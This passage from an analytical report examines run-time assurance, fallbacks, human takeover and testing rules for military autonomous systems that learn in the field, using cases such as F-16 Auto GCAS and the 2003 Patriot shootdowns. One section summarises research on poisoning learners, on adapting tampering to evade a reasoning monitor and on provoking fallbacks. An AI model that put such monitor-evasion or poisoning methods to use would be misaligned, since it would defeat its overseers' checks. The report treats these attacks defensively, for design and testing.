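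Designers therefore can't choose one fallback for every situation. A supply vehicle might stop when it is behind friendly lines, but reverse to its last covered position when it is under fire. It has to detect which situation it is in, and an error could make it choose the wrong fallback. Simple rules that a commander sets in advance for each phase of a mission would be less flexible but easier to test. An enemy who learns what triggers a fallback may also try to set it off.

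### The F-16's last-moment override

Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 up before it hits the ground, is the best-documented fielded example of a military system that takes control at the last moment. However, it doesn't learn, and it overrides a pilot rather than a learned controller.

Hobbs and colleagues list the design priorities of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because the pilot can switch the system off. In a study during its development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", a pull-up when no collision was imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the deaths that occur when F-16 pilots fly into the ground. If pilots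 switched it off on one flight in three, that figure would fall to about 65%. Avoiding nuisance interventions can therefore save more lives than intervening slightly earlier.

The three priorities led to specific requirements. The system must not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is at too steep an angle to the airflow. The pilot must be able to interrupt the manoeuvre, and the system must end it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins, which causes fewer nuisance interventions but gives less protection.

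To set the threshold, the designers used a measure called *time available*. It is zero if the pull-up begins so late that the aircraft would just scrape the ground, and it increases the earlier the pull-up begins. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. From the results, the designers decided to count a pull-up as nuisance-free if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds available, because a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted.

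This leaves very little room for error. In the May 2016 dive over Arizona, the aircraft fell at more than 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponds to at least 1,350 feet of altitude. Errors in the terrain data, the navigation and the predicted pull-up must all fit within the margin.

Waiting also makes each intervention more likely to be justified. Pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so an early alarm would usually be false. Attentive pilots nearly always pull out before the last 1.5 seconds, so if an aircraft is still diving then, its pilot is probably unconscious, distracted or disoriented. The delay excludes most of the safe, deliberate dives, which raises the base rate of real emergencies among those that remain.

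The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, which gives the latest official count available. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the same figures from a company executive.

The difference may partly reflect when each organisation last updated its page, but the organisations can also disagree about what counts as a save. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits a version of the system with three saves of F-22s, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software warned a disoriented pilot, who then recovered the aircraft himself.

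Individual cases provide strong evidence that the system prevents crashes, and better evidence than the totals. Two F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada in 2020, and the system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped, but the Safety Center told Popular Science that their own actions would have come too late (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*). The published totals don't include false fly-ups, so outsiders can't check how well the system meets its second priority.

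The method will be hard to adapt to monitoring tactical decisions. The ground is mapped and stays still, and pilots almost never intend to fly into it. Engineers could also measure when a competent pilot would pull up, but nobody has a comparable measurement of when a competent commander would abandon a route or reject a target.

### Testing the fallback

The robust interventions that Haugh and colleagues called for can take a long time to develop, even when they are simple. The F-16 version of Auto GCAS has only one escape manoeuvre, which pilots already knew from their training. Yet according to Lockheed Martin, research on Auto GCAS lasted nearly three decades, and flight tests on an F-16D began in 2009, five years before the system entered service.

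A fallback that works on one version of an aircraft may not work on another. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring, structural work and a special flight-control computer before they can use Auto GCAS. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* says the work may not be complete until 2028.

The loss that prompted that article also shows how one fault might disable both a system and its fallback. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese pilot reported a mission computer fault and said he could not see his flight path or determine his altitude. He said he was ejecting, and the aircraft disappeared. It did not have Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system could not have acted if the mission computer had failed, because it relies on that computer's data. An earlier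 upgrade had replaced three systems with this one computer. Combining functions saves space, but a single fault can then disable several of them, possibly including the fallback. Tests should therefore include the failures that would make the fallback necessary, as well as aircraft that are working normally but in dangerous positions.

A fallback that rarely operates can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it has a 1% chance of developing a hidden fault each month. If crews check and repair it once a year, it will be unavailable about 6% of the time on average. Monthly checks reduce this to about 0.5%.

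Testing an abort is difficult because a successful test may destroy the machine. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026) describe one solution in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*. Their team tested a system that decides on board when to destroy a missile that strays off course. In September 2025, they installed it on a crewed NASA aircraft and deliberately flew across virtual boundaries.

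The system issued the termination command after boundary crossings and after a simulated loss of GPS. It also correctly disabled itself once the aircraft passed the point after which the test plan no longer allowed termination. Agte and colleagues called its performance flawless and put the cost at less than half that of similar tests by traditional methods. They don't report how many crossings the aircraft made, so the test supports the system's logic but gives little idea of how often it would fail. The aircraft flew home afterwards, so the test covered only the command to destroy a missile.

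The same rules could be wrong in war. On a test range, destroying a missile that has lost GPS protects people outside the range. In combat, an enemy could jam GPS and cause a missile with that rule to destroy itself. Engineers who reuse a tested fallback for a new mission therefore need to review the conditions that trigger it as well as the equipment.

### A person as the fallback

Handing control to a person is an attractive fallback because people can deal with situations that designers did not foresee. It works only if the person has enough time to respond, which is often not the case in an emergency.

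In the 2016 Arizona dive, the student's instructor saw the problem from another aircraft and radioed him to recover as he passed 12,500 feet, then again at 11,000 and 9,000. A warning also sounded in the cockpit. The student was unconscious and did not respond to the calls or the warning, and the aircraft fell from 12,500 to 8,000 feet in roughly five seconds. Similar calls worked for a Taiwanese pilot in December 2025. According to NOWnews, he passed out and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet, but woke after repeated calls from another pilot and flew home safely.

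A warning is more useful when the pilot is conscious. In the F-22 case in which the pilot recovered the aircraft himself, he had not realised how steeply it was descending. The alarm sounded at 1,540 feet above the sea, when the aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet per minute and was about ten seconds from hitting the water. He lost only another 110 feet while recovering. An older system on some fighters recovers the aircraft when the pilot presses a button, but it helps only pilots who know they are disoriented.

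Researchers have measured takeover times more systematically in cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car in non-urgent situations, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 15 m/s, a vehicle would travel between 30 and 390 metres in that time, whereas the monitor in the earlier braking example acts 26.8 metres from an obstacle. People can react faster in an emergency, but they may drive less well. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with five seconds' warning made decisions sooner than drivers with seven, but generally drove worse. Neither experiment involved soldiers or combat, so the figures are only a rough guide.

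Workload makes the problem worse. At one decision a second, the monitor in the base-rate example raises 36 false alarms an hour on each vehicle. An operator supervising ten vehicles would get a false alarm every ten seconds, and only three or four correct alarms an hour. No operator could properly investigate every alarm, and most would presumably start to dismiss them by habit, which would make the human check nearly useless.

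Too few alarms can cause the opposite problem, over-trust. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with reliable gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that sometimes missed events needing a response. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those events, compared with 59% for students who had it. Professional operators might do better, but the experiment shows why a person supervising a reliable system may not reliably catch its failures.

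A remote operator cannot take over a vehicle when the radio link is down, and even a working link can deliver a picture that is several seconds old. If designers expect to lose the link, the vehicle needs a fallback that works without it, and the choice between stopping, continuing and turning back has to be made before the mission. According to the Department of Defense, systems that act without human control shift responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

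### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Because of the aircraft's flight path, the Patriot's software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew accepted the classification and fired.

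The UK Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were generic and had not been adapted to the threat from Iraq. It also found that the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's signal with a friendly code, had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew had limited access to the wider air picture.

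The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that the training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would probably have changed and the software would have reclassified it. Requiring an alarm to persist before acting on it allows time for such corrections. But if the object had been an anti-radiation missile, the delay could have killed the crew.

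In April, Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. The task force also criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units, and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

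The task force's figures show the base-rate problem on a real battlefield. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 Patriot units. The task force estimated that this created potentially millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were three million, an error rate of one in a million would still lead to three attacks on friendly aircraft.

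Human approval did not prevent these errors, in part because the operators had little evidence beyond what the system gave them. An operator who sees only the software's classification has little means of checking it, much like a second monitor that uses the same camera as the first. More human control would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the operators had also had independent information, practice in recognising false alarms and enough time to use both.

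## Attacks on the learner, the monitor and the fallback

Most of the failure rates discussed so far describe accidents. Suppose a vehicle misreads one in 10,000 scenes on ordinary roads. An opponent who finds one of those scenes can recreate it wherever the vehicle goes, and the vehicle may then fail almost every time. The original rate is still correct for ordinary roads, but it doesn't predict how often the vehicle will fail under attack.

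The presence of an opponent also changes other reliability estimates. A record of 3,000 missions without a failure is evidence that the next mission will succeed only if nobody has set up its conditions to make it fail. Two monitors with unrelated errors rarely fail together by accident, but an opponent can search for an input that defeats both.

Haugh and colleagues noted that autonomous systems can be vulnerable to attacks that would matter less against equipment with a human operator. They added that machine learning has its own weaknesses, both during training and in operation. A system that learns in the field has the training and operational weaknesses at the same time.

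### Misleading the learner

*Data poisoning* means supplying a learning system with data chosen to make it learn the wrong thing. An opponent can sometimes do this without breaking into the system. For example, a vehicle that learns from getting stuck will learn from obstacles the enemy has placed as readily as from natural ones.

A running average shows what limits the damage. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, analysed learners that include this simple rule:

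*new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new observation*

where *η* is the learning rate. Suppose a vehicle uses the rule to estimate the normal speed of civilian trucks, which is 40 km/h, and rejects any observation above 60 km/h as implausible. If an opponent controls 5% of the observations, the estimate can settle no higher, on average, than 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 60, or 41 km/h. If the opponent controls 30%, the limit is 46 km/h. The learning rate affects only how quickly the estimate moves. Half the shift takes about 7 observations if *η* is 0.1, and about 69 if it is 0.01. Slow learning therefore gives people more time to notice an attack, but reducing the eventual shift requires limiting the opponent's share of the data or how extreme each observation can be.

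Bose and colleagues calculated limits on the harm from an opponent who watches the learner and adapts to it. In tests on simple image-recognition tasks with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the attacks they tried did less harm than these limits. Designers can use such limits to choose a learner's settings, with some loss of ordinary performance. Bose and colleagues calculated them only for averages and linear classifiers, which are much simpler than the networks in a modern vehicle.

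An attacker may need very little knowledge to do serious damage. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied attackers who controlled one batch of training images and had no access to the model or the other batches. A network learned to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs, two kinds at a time. Distorting images in the third of the five batches reduced its final accuracy from 60.5% to 46.0%. Accuracy also fell on objects from the other batches, from 62.3% to 43.8% for those learned earlier and from 63.9% to 50.2% for those learned later.

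When the researchers instead trained a network on all the images together, the same distortions did not reduce its accuracy on the other objects. This is a good argument for batch retraining on data from many sources, although the evidence comes only from image benchmarks. Replaying old examples also helped, but the researchers ensured that those examples were clean, which an armed force could not do.

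Poisoning can be hard to see in test scores. If testers check the network on images set aside from a poisoned batch, those images contain the same distortions, so the score looks reasonable. Pawlak and colleagues therefore measured how much each batch changed the network's internal activity, and rolled the network back when the change was unusually large. On a larger image benchmark, this caught 80% of one type of attack and 60% of another. About 8% of the batches were poisoned. The reported accuracies imply that, in 1,000 batches, the detector would catch 64 of 80 attacks of the first type and raise about 61 false alarms. For the second type, it would catch 48 of 80 and raise about 106 false alarms.

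Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a method that compares each update with the one before it. They poisoned 10 of 100 batches in two image benchmarks, and the method detected every attack. Accuracy on one benchmark stayed fairly stable under attack, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy would probably have missed the poisoning there. The method can't identify which of the last two updates was harmful, so it discards both, and ten separate attacks could make it discard 20 updates.

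Their theory also shows when detection stops being enough. For a simple linear learner protected by this method, the limit on the final error is proportional to *K*² ÷ *T*, where *K* is the number of poisoned batches and *T* the total number. If an opponent poisons only 10 batches, learning from ten times as many batches reduces the limit to a tenth, but if the opponent keeps poisoning one batch in ten, the limit grows as learning continues. Hu and Duan proved that no learner of the type they studied, which restricts how far each update moves the parameters, can guarantee recovery from persistent attacks that shift the data. Such attacks can look statistically identical to real changes in the surroundings, which is a serious problem in war because the enemy's tactics do change.

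The experiments closest to online learning in the field involve image classifiers that adjust themselves to the images they are classifying. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, tested them against attackers who had the original model and saw the answers to their own images, but could not see the current parameters or other users' images. The table shows error rates on those other users' images, which were small photographs with simulated blur, noise and bad weather:

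| Classifier | No attack | Most harmful attack, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Simplest learner (TENT) | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Learner with averaged updates (CoTTA) | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| Learner with averaged updates (ROID) | 16.4% | 19.1% |

Under attack, the simplest learner did much worse than a classifier that never learned, but the two more cautious learners still did much better than that classifier. Banning learning would therefore have been the wrong response in this experiment. Attacks in bursts did somewhat more harm to the cautious learners, and on a harder benchmark their error rates rose by up to about 10 percentage points. Averaging may not explain all of the difference between the learners, because they also differed in other ways. A longer attack might have moved the learners further.

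Poisoning can affect a machine's model of its own movement as well as its perception. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) substantially reduced performance in simulated control tasks by altering a small share of the data used to update such a model. The altered data passed several checks, including one that adds up small errors, as a drift detector does. In the main experiments the attackers knew the model. They also needed write access to the stored data, so protecting that data is an obvious defence.

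### Getting past the monitor

Conformal anomaly detection limits false alarms on ordinary inputs, but it does not limit how many deliberately altered inputs a monitor misses. An opponent who wants to evade a monitor reliably must control part of the monitor's input and learn what it checks, for example by examining a captured vehicle.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a monitor on a robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The monitor checked whether the robot's plan and actions agreed. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught every case of one plain kind of tampering with the text, but only 1.7% of cases in which the tampering had been adapted to the monitor. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 5%. The monitor also did poorly when attackers altered the camera image, catching between 19% and 38% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

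A monitor on one model may detect an input designed to fool another. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a test on 22 texts that had fooled a classifier for unsafe content. That classifier's own monitor detected nothing unusual, because the attack had made the classifier's scores resemble those for safe text. A monitor on a differently built classifier raised an alarm in 14 of 40 test configurations. This supports using independent evidence, but the sample is small, and the second monitor missed the attack in most configurations.

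Even a useful detector may add less protection than a simple calculation predicts. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a classifier that was right in 55.9% of cases under an attack adapted to the defence, and a detector that caught 73.0% of attacks. If their errors had been unrelated, the two together would have handled 88.1% of cases. The measured figure was 83.1%, or about 17 failures in 100 instead of 12. With two weaker classifiers, the combination did slightly better than predicted, so designers have to measure how much the errors overlap. Catching an attack also doesn't complete the task, since the vehicle still has to stop or find another source of information.

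One remaining sign of an attack is that the system treats two nearly identical scenes differently. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) presents a monitor that compares each new decision with past decisions on similar inputs, without access to the model's internal states. The study tested the monitor's resistance to altered inputs only on image data. If the system learns online, the monitor would need to compare decisions made by the same version of the model, or rerun old inputs after each update.

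An opponent can also poison a monitor that learns. If the monitor keeps updating its baseline for what is normal from recent inputs, the opponent could shift that baseline gradually, as in the truck-speed example. Comparing the monitor with a frozen copy could reveal the shift.

### Provoking the fallback

An opponent can also defeat a system by triggering its safety measures when they aren't needed. Haugh and colleagues gave the example of an uncrewed aircraft that repeatedly takes evasive action because of illusions of nearby objects. They thought this might work much better than against an aircraft with a human pilot, but they did not measure the danger.

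Provoking a fallback probably requires less knowledge than poisoning a learner or evading a monitor. Anyone watching a vehicle may be able to see what makes it stop, even without understanding the learned model. If each stop takes two minutes, 15 provoked stops add half an hour to a journey. The opponent may also be able to choose where the vehicle stops.

Unlike poisoning, these attacks leave obvious signs. The vehicle records each intervention, the interventions may cluster in one area, and a later inspection finds no obstacle. An operator who can compare several vehicles might recognise the pattern after a few stops. A single vehicle without a radio link may not be able to tell an attack from a faulty sensor.

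Requiring two sensors to agree before the vehicle brakes would prevent many provoked stops, but it would make real obstacles easier to hide. Suppose an opponent has a 20% chance of deceiving the camera and a 5% chance of deceiving the laser scanner, whether by creating a false obstacle or concealing a real one. If the two chances are unrelated, the results are:

| The vehicle brakes if | Chance of provoking a needless stop | Chance of hiding a real obstacle |
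|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 24% | 1% |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 1% | 24% |

With a graded response, the vehicle can slow down when one sensor reports an obstacle, then stop if the other sensor also detects it or if the report persists to the last safe stopping point. A false obstacle that disappears as the vehicle approaches then delays the vehicle by only a few seconds, but one that persists will still stop it.

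Designers may also want to limit how often a fallback can operate. Ignoring collision warnings after the third in an hour would be dangerous, because the fourth could be real. A safer design keeps the collision check active and changes the plan after repeated stops, for example by choosing another road or returning to base. The opponent may still prevent the mission, but does not make the vehicle crash.

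An opponent can also deliberately trigger the defences that protect the learner. Hu and Duan's method discards two updates at every alarm, so frequent enough alarms can stop the system from learning. They acknowledged that if nearly every batch were poisoned, rejecting suspicious batches would discard the whole sequence.

### What the defences cost

Haugh and colleagues expected that armed forces would often have to give up some mission capability to make their systems more robust against the worst outcomes. If a system learns, armed forces may also have to accept that it adapts more slowly.

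Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered a recording since the sensor made it. They would help against attackers who tamper with stored data, but not against an enemy who stages an event in front of the camera, because that recording is authentic. People or independent sensors would have to confirm what happened. If the system learns only from confirmed experiences and they can confirm only one in ten, a lesson that needs 200 examples will take 2,000 encounters.

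**Delayed learning.** Holding new data for two days before the system learns from it gives analysts time to look for poisoning. Suppose a fleet runs 50 missions a day and the enemy adopts a tactic that makes 5% of them fail. If learning would have countered the tactic immediately, the delay causes about five failed missions. That may be acceptable if a poisoned update could reach the whole fleet.

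**Limited learning.** Smaller or more restrained updates slow both useful and harmful learning, and they don't protect every skill equally. In one of Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, stronger restraint reduced an attack's effect on later learning by about 40% but more than doubled its effect on earlier skills. A daily limit on how much the system can learn from one place or source would make it harder for an opponent to dominate the data, but it would also slow adaptation when a real change affects only one place.

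Extra independent sensors add weight and expense, and they can fail. If two sensors are each unavailable 3% of the time, requiring both to work before departure will cancel about 6% of missions.

Testing an update on hidden cases can reveal poisoning that a check on the incoming data would miss, provided that the cases come from a separate, trusted source. But if a vehicle carries the cases and the enemy captures it, the enemy may discover them. Keeping them at a base is safer, but a vehicle without a radio link then can't adopt an update until it returns. Developers also have to replace cases that may have leaked.

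Adversarial testing, which the Department of Defense recommends, should target the learned system, its monitor and its fallback together, because a defence for one may create a weakness in another. The attackers need to know how the monitor works and have time to adapt. The monitor in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* would have scored perfectly in a trial that used only the paper's plain text tampering. Defenders also need time to adapt. Hu, Sun and Zheng's attack succeeded against defences not tailored to it, and tailored defences might work better.

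The weakness may also lie in how a unit uses the system. Haugh and colleagues pointed out that adversarial testing can expose problems in the operating plan or the training data as well as in the machine. For example, a convoy that takes the same road every day gives an opponent repeated chances to influence what its vehicles learn. Changing the route might reduce that risk more easily than changing the software.

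If a skilled team attacks a system for two weeks and finds no serious failure, the result is useful evidence but does not give a failure rate. The attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy might do, so the formula for a run of clean trials does not apply. Two weeks of testing for every update would also rule out daily learning. Testers could instead attack the learning procedure, with its limits and monitors in place, and allow any update that stays within those limits. A useful update outside the limits would have to wait for another round of testing.

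## Military rules for systems that learn after fielding

US rules do not forbid weapons from learning in the field. They require the armed forces to test changes to a weapon, but the rules seem to be written for changes made by engineers, so officials have to interpret them when a weapon changes itself. The main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the whole department. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original policy, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the directive was the first major update since 2012.

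The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed vehicles, such as a supply vehicle that has learned to avoid brown ground, but the department's autonomy guidebook recommends applying the same principles to all autonomous systems.

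### Duties under Directive 3000.09

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every shot. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out that the directive does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

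One rule comes close to requiring run-time assurance. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. To comply, the weapon must detect when it is about to exceed a limit and have a fallback. A clock and a position sensor are enough to check time and area, but they can't check the choice of target.

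The directive also sets out what must happen when a weapon changes after its first operational tests:

| Change | Duty |
|---|---|
| Any further change to the system | Test it appropriately, to ensure that critical safety features still work as well as before |
| A new or revised operating state | Run additional tests tailored to that state |
| A change in how the system moves between states | Possibly repeat operational testing of the whole system |
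| Algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures that differ substantially from those approved | Obtain a new senior review if the change falls outside the earlier approval |
| A planned modification of the weapon | Conduct a legal review |

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, decides how much testing must follow a change. Taken literally, the directive's phrase "any further changes" includes every update a system makes to its own parameters. The learning rule in NASA's F-15 could change the networks' weights 80 times a second, and nobody could test each version. Officials could reasonably treat the learning procedure and its limits as the approved design, and require new tests only when the system goes outside those limits. The directive doesn't explicitly provide for this, so a programme would need to agree it with the test office before fielding.

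The rule on operating states is also hard to apply to systems that learn. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". If that status includes the learned parameters, every update creates a new state that may need its own tests. If the status includes only modes such as searching and tracking, a weapon could learn to identify targets quite differently without entering a new state.

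Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. Exempt weapons include operator-supervised ones that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects such as missiles. An air-defence battery like the Patriot would probably qualify. Learning does not remove the exemption, so a defensive weapon that learned in the field could avoid senior review, though its owners would still have to test it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules.

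Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing. Neither duty requires an onboard monitor. Engineers who analysed recordings every three months might satisfy both, even though a system that learns online could change greatly between analyses.

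Other parts of the directive fit batch retraining better. Testers must confirm that people can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data, and reviewers must see evidence that they can do so fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department therefore wants weapons that adapt, but the directive describes people making the changes.

### The advisory guidebooks

The department's two 2025 test guidebooks cover learning in much more detail, but they are not binding. The Department of Defense says the autonomy guidebook "is not a directive", so its nine methods for systems that learn in operation, including runtime assurance, are only recommendations. The guidebook also reprints the testing rules from Directive 3000.09, which remain binding. A programme manager can therefore decide against a run-time monitor without breaking a rule in the guidebook, but must still test a changed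 weapon.

The companion guidebook on AI is also guidance, and the Department of Defense left a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later editions. Reinforcement learning trains a system through the rewards and penalties that follow its actions. A vehicle might learn this way from getting stuck. The gap therefore affects some of the systems most likely to learn in the field.

A good reason to keep these methods advisory for now is that many are immature, and a compulsory method that works badly would use up time testers could spend on a better one. The autonomy guidebook also warns that overly burdensome or outdated testing could delay useful learning systems. But programmes may ignore advice, especially when they have few specialists to explain it.

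The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each from a different military AI project, and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, which were set out in a 2021 memo and encourage real-time monitoring. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, a team that plans monitoring late may find that the system does not record the data a monitor needs.

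The same audit found that the division responsible for teaching these tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The operational test office has also lost staff, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 people to 46 in May 2025. Each round of testing needs people to plan it, watch it and judge the results, so the cut will probably affect the testing of systems that change often more than that of systems tested once.

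### US policy changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated directive appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions, which determine which weapons need senior review.

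The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also requires contract terms to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that national security agencies rely on. This could affect retraining, because a supplier that can send new parameters straight to a fielded weapon can modify it. The armed forces may therefore have to control the release of updates themselves.

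Other new policies favour speed, including an October 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons. As The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports, the armed services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. They will generally complete legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so the final terms may differ.

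Avoiding identical reviews makes sense for a fixed system, but a weapon that learns online may not keep the same configuration for a day. A material change can also trigger a review only if somebody notices it. Even during a 10-day review, a weapon that updated its parameters every hour would go through 240 versions.

The Pentagon's new rules on AI-written software treat code and learned parameters very differently. Since September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any change that an AI tool makes to safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule clearly applies if a coding tool rewrites one line of a vehicle's braking software, but it is much less clear whether it applies when online learning alters a million parameters that influence when the vehicle brakes, even though this could affect the vehicle more.

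The Pentagon is also changing who tests autonomous weapons. Under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September 2026, officials are to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and try out a buying process built on rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a joint task force that would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that project leaders have since set near-term deadlines for the work.

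Putting testers and users in one organisation could make repeated testing much quicker, because data from the field would reach the testers directly. It could also weaken the testers' independence, because they might work for a commander who needs a weapon next week and so has a reason to accept a doubtful update.

Human supervision may also be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If such systems are fielded, people will have to catch bad decisions after the AI has begun acting on them.

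### The United Kingdom, NATO and the Political Declaration

The reliability principle in the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly as systems learn and evolve or move to new settings. JSP 936, the ministry's November 2024 publication on dependable AI, gives project teams instructions for applying the policy's principles. The first part of a JSP (joint service publication) is a directive that defence staff must follow, so it has more force than the American guidebooks.

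NATO's principles of responsible use, which its members adopted in 2021, are more general. They call for testing across a system's whole life and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both apply to a system that learns, but neither specifies how often to test it or how much it may change between tests.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative that is not legally binding, has the most direct international wording on this subject. It states that countries should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated in military systems that learn by themselves or receive continuous updates. According to the Department of Defense, 58 countries have endorsed the declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan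 and Australia. Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan have not.

This wording permits learning in the field only if the safeguards keep working as the system learns. A proven backup controller that learning cannot alter would meet this condition for collision avoidance. The condition is harder to meet when the safeguard is itself a learned skill, such as recognising civilians, because updates can erode it.

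### When a learned change needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol, but the United States is not. US policy still requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to the modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

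Reviewers consider, among other things, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. For a weapon that identifies its own targets, the answer depends heavily on test results. If the software later learns to identify targets differently, the legal conclusion may rest on evidence about an earlier version.

Article 36 does not define how much a weapon must change to become new. The 2006 guide to these reviews by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review. That works well for a new warhead, because somebody decides to fit it. A weapon that learns online may change without anyone deciding to modify it or knowing that it has changed.

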